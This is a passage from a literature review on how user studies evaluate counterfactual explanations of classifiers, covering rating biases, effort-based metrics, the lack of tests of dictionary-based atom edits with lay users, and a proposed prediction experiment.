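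The five ratings were also closely related, with a single underlying factor accounting for 74% of their variation. People who liked an explanation tended to rate it as plausible, accurate and sufficiently detailed. A high plausibility rating may therefore mostly reflect general approval, and none of the ratings measures whether participants understood the classifier.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) raises a different objection to distance. A change that looks small to a model's designer may take a user a lot of effort. The researchers checked existing measures against the preferences of 20 crowd-workers, then studied 41 people over two days with realistic credit applications. They conclude that measures of the effort a change requires should be adapted to the person. This matters for someone seeking a loan but much less for an engineer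 inspecting an image classifier, who doesn't have to carry out the change.

Other studies largely leave open how different kinds of counterfactual compare. For *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated 30 scenarios on eight qualities, and the researchers modelled overall satisfaction from the other ratings. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) notes that many user studies compare counterfactuals with no explanation at all. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment that does compare several types, in which people estimate house prices with a model's help, but its data are tabular and its main hypothesis concerns explanations that give intervals.

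None of these studies tests dictionary-based explanations with lay users. Pathologists have judged SCALE's images, and people in the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues named atoms and predicted where those atoms would be active. Neither group had to learn how a classifier decides. The claim that atom edits are easier for lay users to understand therefore has no direct experimental support.

A useful experiment would measure how well explanations help people predict a classifier's output, rather than whether people approve of them. The researchers would plant a known cue in an image classifier, show each group a different kind of explanation, and ask everyone to predict the output for new images. One group should see the nearest change in pixels, one a named atom edit, one the same edit without the name, and one no explanation. A fifth group should see realistic edits of an atom that the classifier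 ignores. If that group becomes as confident as the others but predicts worse, people are finding a false explanation persuasive because it is plausible.
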